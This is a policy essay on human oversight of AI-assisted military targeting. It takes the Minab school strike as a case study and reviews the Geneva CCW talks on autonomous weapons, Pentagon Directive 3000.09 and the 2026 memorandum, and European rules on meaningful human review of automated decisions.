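In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said they did it for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts, built into the platform on which staff develop targets, that prompted users to verify the information again. All of these claims come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed them nor published anything that would refute them.

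If CNN's sources are right, neither old data nor a rushed review fully explains the deaths. The system showed that the data was old, and commanders rushed the review; nothing in CNN's account blames Maven for the hurry. The case that AI-assisted speed caused the deaths also depends on the claim that, without the software, the staff could not have put so many targets on the first day's list and would have had more time for each. That is plausible, given how much labour Maven saves, but nobody has produced evidence of it for this strike. The Belgrade bombing is a reason for caution, because stale records and an ignored doubt were enough to destroy the wrong building in 1999.

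The alerts also complicate the comparison between the two drafts of the barracks file. Draft A, which showed the date of the last identification, looked much safer than draft B, which left it out. At Minab, the commanders apparently had something like draft A with an explicit warning, and still approved the strike.

### Which check could have caught it

The people who maintained the database had the longest opportunity, about ten years. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency for this entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, but couldn't say which. Another official said that analysts work from lists going back years and may not notice when conditions on the ground change.

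In a letter of 24 July to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the assessment of the school as early as 2019. Staff nevertheless kept revalidating it as a target. According to a follow-up described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note that the site was a school. The analyst had time and reason to doubt the label, and spoke up, but nothing forced anyone else to settle the doubt before the next revalidation. Kaine asked what formal procedures exist for raising such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards, which is probably the most useful question anyone has put to the Pentagon about this strike.

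Each revalidation would have looked like a further check in the file, but if the reviewers checked the entry only against itself, five revalidations gave no more assurance than one. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the database. The people who approved targets therefore did not learn of the changes.

The next chance came in the weeks before the war. One of the Post's sources said staff were then adding hundreds of locations to the target set, and another said the volume could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. If the alerts covered the school, they had reason to look at it again, but they may not have had time and could not delay the strikes.

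Albergotti's military experts described another review, in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when people confirm the targets. Anything odd would normally go to computer vision software that compares images pixel by pixel, but the experts did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers without older images beside the new ones had little reason to doubt the site. The July reports undercut that explanation, because reviewers who could see the alerts did have a reason, and if the alerts stayed in the development platform, the process had removed their only reason to look by giving them a list without the alerts.

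Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, would not accept the lack of an alert as an excuse. Bryant, who has called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that out-of-date imagery is common in operations, and that the image and the initial intelligence are therefore "just the start" of a targeter's work. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. Such an automatic search would have taken almost no extra work and would have drawn on evidence from outside the database. It is also the clearest case in this story for using more software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and it is hard to see how a web search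 could have been infeasible with weeks to prepare.

The approving commander was less able to find the error but better able to prevent it. A three-star officer usually gives approval, according to a former senior official, though it is still unclear who approved this target. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. That is likely, but we learn very little from it. A commander reading a long list would not have known about the blue and pink walls. But CNN's sources say that senior commanders knew much of the intelligence was old, and only someone at that level could leave the flagged targets off the first day's list.

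By the time of the launch, almost nobody was in a position to notice that people were at the school. Video that eight munitions experts reviewed for the Post appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. A Tomahawk has no pilot, and a crew launching one from a ship works from coordinates, so seeing the people there would have required a drone or another live sensor over the site. A father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Post that teachers were calling parents to collect their children and that he was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. He said this was after 11:20, more than half an hour later than the time the governor gave. On either account, people were at the school in the middle of a Saturday morning, and live video might have shown them.

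After a strike, analysts are supposed to find out what went wrong while the campaign can still benefit. For this strike, they finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and both pointed to American responsibility. The third stage, in which analysts usually go through all the imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the service members involved. An unnamed US official gave CNN a different reason for the delay, saying that the independent inquiry had replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Either way, the officers who approved thousands more targets that spring probably did so without a full account of how this one was approved.

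Nobody has made public how many targets carried a warning. If only a few did, the commanders ignored a clear signal, but if most did, the alert on the school was one of hundreds, and a careful officer could have stopped noticing them. Even then, the force could have postponed strikes on flagged buildings that didn't need to be hit by surprise, instead of checking every building before the deadline. Surprise matters for missile launchers and aircraft, which can move once the bombing starts, but the building at Minab had been in the same place since at least 2013. The force could have left it until the second day or later and taken a new picture first.

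## What states have agreed and disputed at the UN weapons convention

Beyond the general duty to take feasible precautions, no treaty requires a force to take that new picture or sets out how closely a person must check a target that software has proposed. States have come closest to writing such a rule in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. But the talks there concern autonomous weapons, and delegations argued until the last day over the definition that determines whether the results cover a person approving an AI-drafted strike.

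### A forum where one state can block

The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. It takes its decisions by consensus, so any one state can block them. In 2023 the parties mandated a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The Group could therefore draft rules without settling whether they would be legally binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft called the rolling text, and delegations worked on it over 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026.

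Much of the evidence about the final week comes from transcripts that the UN generates with automatic speech recognition. They are not official records, and they contain obvious errors, such as "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems). They are more reliable for a state's argument than for its exact words.

According to the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September, the Chair removed a paragraph from an earlier draft of the report because delegations could not reach consensus on its verb. The paragraph would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal but did not block the report.

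### From "nominal human input" to "control and human judgment"

The July 2024 rolling text addressed human approval that is only nominal. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, reproduces the draft, whose definition covered any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. The definition also covered weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without appropriate human involvement and judgment. Article 36 supported this clause as a guard against bad-faith readings and loopholes. Without it, a state could add a confirm button to an autonomous weapon and declare it no longer autonomous.

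The same draft prohibited autonomous weapons that "operate without appropriate control or human judgement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists a similar prohibition in the November 2024 version.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, omitted both the clause on nominal input and the prohibition. It stated instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects lawful, and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it. These included a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and due regard for ethical considerations. They also included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a bar on significant changes to the mission without human intervention. The text also called on states to prevent and mitigate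 automation bias "as much as possible", and to provide understandable interfaces and training.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, explains that the December revision moved the phrase on judgment and control from the existing duties under IHL to the rules specific to autonomous weapons. The move suited states that deny that IHL separately requires human control, as Australia, Israel and Turkey did in the final week.

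| | July 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons needing only nominal human input | Covered | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| People's role | Weapons without appropriate control or human judgment prohibited | Human judgment and control "needed" | Human judgment and control | Control and human judgment |
| Understanding the weapon | Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Users understand its capabilities and limits | Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Its use and effects "can be understood" |

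### What went in the last week

The draft report of July 2026 was stronger than the December text in one respect. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39 required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four terms from 2024 that were missing from the December text. Paragraph 36 still required human judgment and control and listed measures for it. The ICRC urged states to keep all of these provisions.

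An approver would notice the difference most with traceability. If software is traceable, someone can find out which photograph or intercept led it to label a building a missile store, and how old that evidence is. Explainability is a weaker safeguard, because the reasons the software gives for a label can make people more likely to agree with it even when it is wrong.

On 3 September the Chair kept the paragraph but conceded that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed concepts in IHL or as having a shared meaning. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, the Chair also changed the text so that states would no longer have to ensure that people understood the weapon, only that it "can be understood". The reason is fair, but the change lets a state meet the standard with a system that its engineers understand and the officer on duty does not.

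EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the Group adopted its report on Friday 4 September. The Chair had stopped the clock that afternoon so that talks could continue past the deadline, and called delegations back for 7.30 in the evening. The final text dropped the four terms and the reference to ethical considerations. The Washington Post reported that it also dropped human review of targets that AI had identified. The remaining requirement, according to a United Nations transcript of the Chair's presentation the following week, was that the weapons' use and anticipated effects can be understood.

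At the same meeting, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but it did not name the delegations. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, described the outcome as a lowered threshold for human control.

In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on paragraphs 35 to 38, the United States proposed that humans assess the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths and injuries, instead of legal obligations. It argued that IHL always requires some assessment of effects and that the Group had already agreed on this in 2019. It also treated a responsible chain of human command and steps to limit civilian harm as always required, while measures such as deactivating a weapon would apply only where feasible.

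This was an improvement in one way, because it mentioned dead and injured civilians and made the assessment compulsory. But software already estimates effects. Someone still has to decide whether the estimated deaths are excessive, and a duty to assess "obligations" covers that decision more clearly than a duty to assess "effects".

### Word order

Delegations spent much of the week discussing the difference between "human judgment and control" and "control and human judgment". "Human" seems to apply to both nouns in the first, older phrase, but it applies only to judgment in the newer one. Pakistan warned that control might then be something a machine exercises over itself.

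The United Kingdom preferred the new word order because human supervision is only one part of how armed forces control their weapons. On this view, the judgment has to be human, and technical limits can then put it into effect. Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase encouraged readers to expect continuous human control over a weapon in operation.

Norway was sceptical of the reversal and wanted safeguards elsewhere in return for accepting it, because it regarded the old phrase as already a major concession. Belgium too called the old phrase a compromise, since many states had originally asked for meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the Group to link "human" to both words. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event that week whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

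The British argument is stronger than its critics allowed, because a weapon that physically cannot leave a two-kilometre square may be under firmer control than one with a tired supervisor. But a limit set in advance can also be used in place of human judgment, as the ceiling on civilian deaths in Gaza could be. The Chair tried to address this concern by adding a sentence saying that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". This satisfied Greece, but Sri Lanka objected that "indirectly" would let machines attack based on programming done before the mission.

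### When the judgment has to happen

The Chair's suggested wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of an attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. Israel objected that this might require a human determination for each use, whereas in its view the law requires a lawful outcome and leaves the decision-making process to the state. Norway thought the wording was too weak, because a determination made before activation can become outdated. The duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

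Pakistan worried that a state could meet the whole obligation by deciding in good faith beforehand that the use would be lawful, even if it had no means of constraining what the weapon then did. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. Ireland had proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that an air-defence system has seconds to respond and a person could not usefully step in. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a fresh judgment at some point, people must be able to apply that judgment then.

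Norway's reading seems the most sensible. Under it, a crew facing an incoming missile needs to do almost nothing more, since the law requires little fresh judgment in those few seconds, while a staff with a week to look at a warehouse needs to do a good deal. Israel's emphasis on outcomes has a practical weakness because nobody can see the outcome beforehand, and at Minab only the process could have been corrected in time.

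Several delegations raised the problem of approvals that are only a formality, though in other words. Nigeria said that indirect control must not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural". The draft barred substantial changes to a weapon's mission unless a human made or authorised them, and Belgium pointed out that this could be any human. For example, the weapon could propose a change to an employee of its manufacturer, who would click to accept it. Belgium wanted the text to specify a person operating the system. An operator would be better placed to decide, but could still accept a change without thinking about it.

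### Why some states want a treaty and others do not

Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. It also considers the CCW the only proper place for the subject and wanted the Group to continue as a forum for discussion.

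Turkey put the most detailed reservations on record. Shortly before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said Turkey would join the consensus on several understandings. Turkey understood the references to control and human judgment to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct human control at every phase. It understood "must" to reflect only the duties each state already has, which matters to Turkey because it is not a party to the First Additional Protocol. Turkey could accept the text largely because, on this reading, it adds no legal obligations. The delegate also repeated that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

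China supports human control in principle but resists much of what would make it specific, which puts it closer to Russia than its choice of words suggests. It called human control the core of the paragraph, treated judgment as one part of control, and was ready to return to the old word order. But it objected to "responsible" chains of command on the grounds that responsibility is a subjective matter for each state, and it found limits on duration and area too restrictive. It also feared that a ban on changing a weapon's parameters after activation would amount to constant human control.

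The United States raised more technical objections. On 3 September it judged that the draft identified prohibitions and regulations well enough and was a sound basis for further talks, but it still wanted the text to state existing rules correctly and present nothing else as law. This is a reasonable demand of a legal text, though in practice it favours deletion, because the quickest way to correct a sentence that goes beyond existing law is to remove it.

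The states that want a treaty think existing law is too general for machines that choose their own targets, and that separate national interpretations would erode that law. Their number grew as the deadline approached. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security, and that delay lets the technology overtake whatever they have agreed.

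The ICRC also wants a treaty, one that would add to existing law. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but because its status depends on its use, it may be carrying civilians again before the missile arrives. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could hit a missile launcher but not a warehouse that is a military objective only while it stores missiles. The rule would not apply to an approver who sends a piloted aircraft to the same warehouse relying on an outdated label, although that approver faces the same uncertainty.

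Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) acknowledges that the adopted report does not reflect all the Group's progress, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Two years earlier, Article 36 expected states to weaken the text, doubted that they would agree on it, and recommended taking the matter to the UN General Assembly. States did weaken the text, but they also agreed on it, and the two are probably connected.

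### What the parties decided in November

The Group's report left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In a statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned states not to wait any longer if people are to keep meaningful control of force.

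The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which goes further than the 2023 mandate to work only on elements of one. But the wording does not require the instrument to be legally binding, so a political declaration could satisfy it, and the consensus rule lets any state, including Russia or Turkey, insist on one. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. If 98 states support a treaty, a simple majority vote among the 128 parties would probably have produced a stronger mandate, but the resulting treaty might not have included the states that build most of the weapons.

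### When an approval takes a weapon outside the definition

All the wording on control and judgment applies only to systems that meet the definition in paragraph 25. In the December text, such a system combines weapons with other components and can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A person who approves each target is intervening, so the approval may take the system outside the rules, which set no standard for that approval.

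The Chair's explanation of the final paragraph limits this somewhat. Before the adoption, the Chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself should therefore remain covered even if its operator has turned on a confirmation setting that can be switched off, because the drone still has that capability. A weapon that cannot fire without confirmation might not be covered, because it cannot engage a target by itself.

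A second exclusion, in paragraph 25(a), covers cases in which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The Chair recorded that a specific group means one that those people "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they pick only a category and the system determines which objects belong to it, the system still falls within the definition.

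Three invented cases on the same stretch of coast show where this becomes difficult:

- An officer sends a drone to attack any missile truck it finds. The officer has chosen a category and the drone chooses the trucks, so the definition covers it.
- An officer picks out the three trucks beside the warehouse and sends a drone after them. They are a specific group, and the exclusion applies. That seems right, since otherwise the definition would take in many ordinary guided missiles.
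- Software searches the coast and drafts strikes on 200 trucks and buildings. An officer approves the list with one click, and drones carry out the attacks without further intervention.

Each target in the 200 drafts is specific, and a person with authority has accepted all of them. Whether the officer has determined the group depends on how the officer approved it. An officer who went through the entries, asked for new pictures of some and struck out thirty can reasonably claim to have determined it. If the officer would have signed any list, the officer has not determined the group, and under the Chair's wording the rules should cover the drones. Whether the rules apply therefore depends on whether the approval was nominal or rested on the officer's own assessment of the targets, although the text no longer has a term for this distinction.

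Israel, one of the states that wanted the exclusion, argued that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to a United Nations transcript. This is convincing for the three trucks, but for the list of 200 it assumes that a human determined the targets, which is the point in dispute. The software determined them, and the officer may only have clicked to approve.

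The debate on paragraph 25, in the United Nations (2026) transcript, exposed another weakness, the time that can pass between identifying a target and attacking it. Ireland called the sentence on specific targets a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable as time passes and the weapon travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Israel opposed a reference to the moment of engagement. The Chair's recorded explanation covers who determined the group but not when. An officer who identified a barracks in 2017 would have determined a specific target, even if the building is now a school.

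Bangladesh wanted to write "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each member of the group. Korea and the Chair thought "specific" was redundant there. The change would have helped a little with the 200 drafts, because an officer would have had to say they had determined every entry, which is harder to claim after approving them all with one click.

It is doubtful how far any of these distinctions would bind a state, because the Chair's statement was an oral explanation of a report that is not itself law. Turkey, the only delegation to speak immediately afterwards, did not comment on the explanation, but put on record that paragraph 25 is descriptive and, by its own terms, leaves later definitions open. Still, the phrase "themselves determined" is probably the best starting point in the record for a state that wants to argue in the coming negotiations that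 rubber-stamp approval does not count.

Restoring the July 2024 clause would be more direct, but its wording also poses a problem. It covered weapons that "require" only nominal input, which seems to describe the machine rather than how people use it. A system that fires after one click requires only a click, even if a conscientious officer spends an hour on the decision first. Read that way, the clause would cover nearly every weapon with a confirm button. If it instead depended on how officers behave, it could cover a weapon on a busy night but not on a quiet one, and a lawyer reviewing the weapon before purchase could not tell whether it would be covered. A workable version might depend on whether the force has given approvers the time, evidence and authority to refuse, which a reviewer can check in advance.

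### Decision support outside the talks

Even the 2024 clause would probably have missed most of the software that drafts strikes. It applied to weapon systems after activation, and a program that ranks buildings on a headquarters screen is not a weapon. The later drafts have the same limit. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June 2026 definition, which covers weapons together with "functionally integrated technological components". A system like Maven could come close to meeting that definition if it sent its choices directly to a launcher, but it falls outside the definition while separate people plan the strike and release the weapon.

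Under the December text, states are to mitigate automation bias, although the text is about weapons that act without human intervention. Planners and supervisors can trust such weapons too much. But the person most exposed to the bias is the one who has to accept or reject a machine's proposal, and that person usually works with a system the text does not cover.

The ordinary law still applies to decision support software that falls outside the definition. The elements agreed in Geneva do not replace the duty to verify targets, and *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that armed forces must take precautions to verify at every stage of using such software. It adds that some precautions specific to the software are possible, and at times legally required, at points in the process beyond the human operator. The rules for decision support lack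 the kind of detail that delegations argued over in Geneva, such as who must make the assessment and what the user must understand about the system.

SIPRI (2025) recommends that states consider whether decision-support systems need their own multilateral process, and recognises that either choice has drawbacks. Much of the work on autonomous weapons would carry over, especially on oversight and accountability, but decision support also raises questions that those talks have barely explored. Adding it to the existing negotiations would save time at the start, but would give 128 governments, any of which can block the result, a reason to defend software that many of them already use, from digital maps to blast models. A separate process could concentrate on the person who approves the decision, but it is unlikely to be quick, given that talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade.

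## Laws and directives that demand more than a token review

A separate process could build on existing government rules for people who act on a machine's output. American weapons rules set a demanding standard for human judgment but leave it largely undefined. European rules for loans, jobs and benefits specify in much more detail what the reviewer must be able to do.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

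The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current public text requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, 2023).

This rule governs design, so a weapon complies if an officer could use it carefully, even if the officers on duty have 72 seconds for each target. Another paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, but it gives no way to measure whether they have.

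The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, but a flexible standard constrains people only if someone works out what it requires in a particular case, and the directive doesn't do that for approvals. American allies have the same problem. Britain's defence ministry asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

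The directive is more specific about equipment. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the data sources. Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help with these reviews, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

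### Why the directive misses the software that drafts strikes

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so its requirements for interfaces, testing and auditable data do not apply to targeting software at a headquarters. The directive does cover a weapon whose own software finds possible targets, points them out to the operator and prioritizes the selected ones, even though the headquarters software can do much the same thing.

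An approval can also exempt the weapon itself from senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review if it has no autonomous mode. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Suppose the drones in the example of the 200 drafted strikes could not attack without an approved list. If the officer's one click counts as selection, the drones are semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

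The directive requires the operator to keep control over the decision to select targets, so approving one without reviewing it probably does not comply. But the directive sets no minimum for how much review is required. The definition discussed in Geneva has nearly the same weakness.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close the gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for only an update. The update seems easier to defend, because a definition that covers every program feeding a strike could include digital maps and weather forecasts.

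Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead add duties for decision-support systems to the directive. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and people would review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. The military would have to keep logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning, and the software itself would undergo a mandatory legal review. Logs would have helped at Minab, where it is still unclear who approved the target. The demand for careful review is weaker, because "carefully" is no easier to measure than "appropriate".

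### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about adopting AI faster. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in it. It holds commanders responsible at every level, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties.

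The deadline was 3 September, the day before the Geneva group adopted its report. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the Pentagon's timetable for a new command for drones and robots but did not mention a revised directive. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since the Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it.

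Congress may act first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Both the directive and the framework call for appropriate judgment, but the directive only requires designs that allow it, while the framework would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If an approver refused a strike on a school because the picture was old, others could then learn from the record.

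This was a committee draft, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two thirds.

Better wording will not help much if programmes ignore it. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

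### Automation bias in the 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It isn't legally binding, but it applies to military AI in general, which includes decision-support systems. Under one clause, states should train the people who "use or approve the use of" these systems to understand their limits, make judgments that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

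The clause addresses the right problem, but its only remedy is training. Training may help, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But it does not shorten a queue of 400 drafts or stop a superior from questioning every refusal.

### What a supplier can demand

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

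Neither refusal concerned the person who approves an AI-drafted strike. A ban on fully autonomous weapons permits a system in which someone approves each target. A company that cannot see a classified operation cannot tell whether that person took an hour or a second. A supplier also has no authority over officers, so it cannot give them more time or protect them when they reject a strike.

A contract can influence what the people approving AI drafts see. It could require every draft to show the dates of its sources, or require the software to leave the sentence on proportionality for a person to write. It could also require the customer to keep logs.

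The June memorandum limits how a supplier could enforce such terms. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can block, disable or materially alter a system the forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects these principles to become contract requirements. A supplier could then agree on features with the Pentagon beforehand, but it could not switch off the software during a war on the grounds that officers were approving drafts without reading them.

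### More than a token gesture

European data-protection law has dealt with sham approvals for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim that a person decided. For example, a bank that lets software refuse loans could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk press a button.

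The EU's data-protection authorities said in guidance they revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data.

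Courts can use a test like this. Uber maintained that staff had reviewed its software's fraud findings before the company deactivated drivers' accounts, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic.

A targeting staff would find the test awkward because authority and competence often belong to different people. An image analyst may be able to tell that the barracks has become a school, but the authority to refuse the strike belongs to the commander, who may not be able to read the image. An approver who signs draft B, which omits the date of the last identification, also fails the requirement to consider all the relevant data, however hard they work.

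But the test would not catch every bad approval. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, the senior commanders could probably have shown that they had authority, competence and access to the warnings. The guidance is much better at identifying reviewers who could not have changed the outcome than those who could have but were in a hurry.

Britain has a similar rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, but it gives the people affected the right to be informed, to make representations, to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of review count as meaningful, and could use that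 power to tighten or weaken the test.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gives the practical detail in its guidance on AI, which it wrote before the Act and put under review when the Act passed. It asks reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, look at all the available input data, and take additional factors into account. The last task matters most when a draft leaves something out, because an approver who has to consider something outside the file has a reason to look at a map and may see the block of flats.

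### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where the software makes recommendations for people to decide on. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

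Awareness is a weak safeguard, since warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect in the experiments with biased writing assistants. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

None of this covers a military targeting system, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so there is no record yet of how regulators enforce Article 14. A company that sells similar software to police forces and armies may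 eventually build the oversight features for both, but the Act does not require it to.

### When the score is already the decision

The European ruling most relevant to an AI-drafted strike concerns a German woman whom a bank refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, arguing that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

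In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection that could have left the woman with nobody who had to answer her. SCHUFA knew how the score was produced but claimed not to decide, while the bank decided but could not explain the score.

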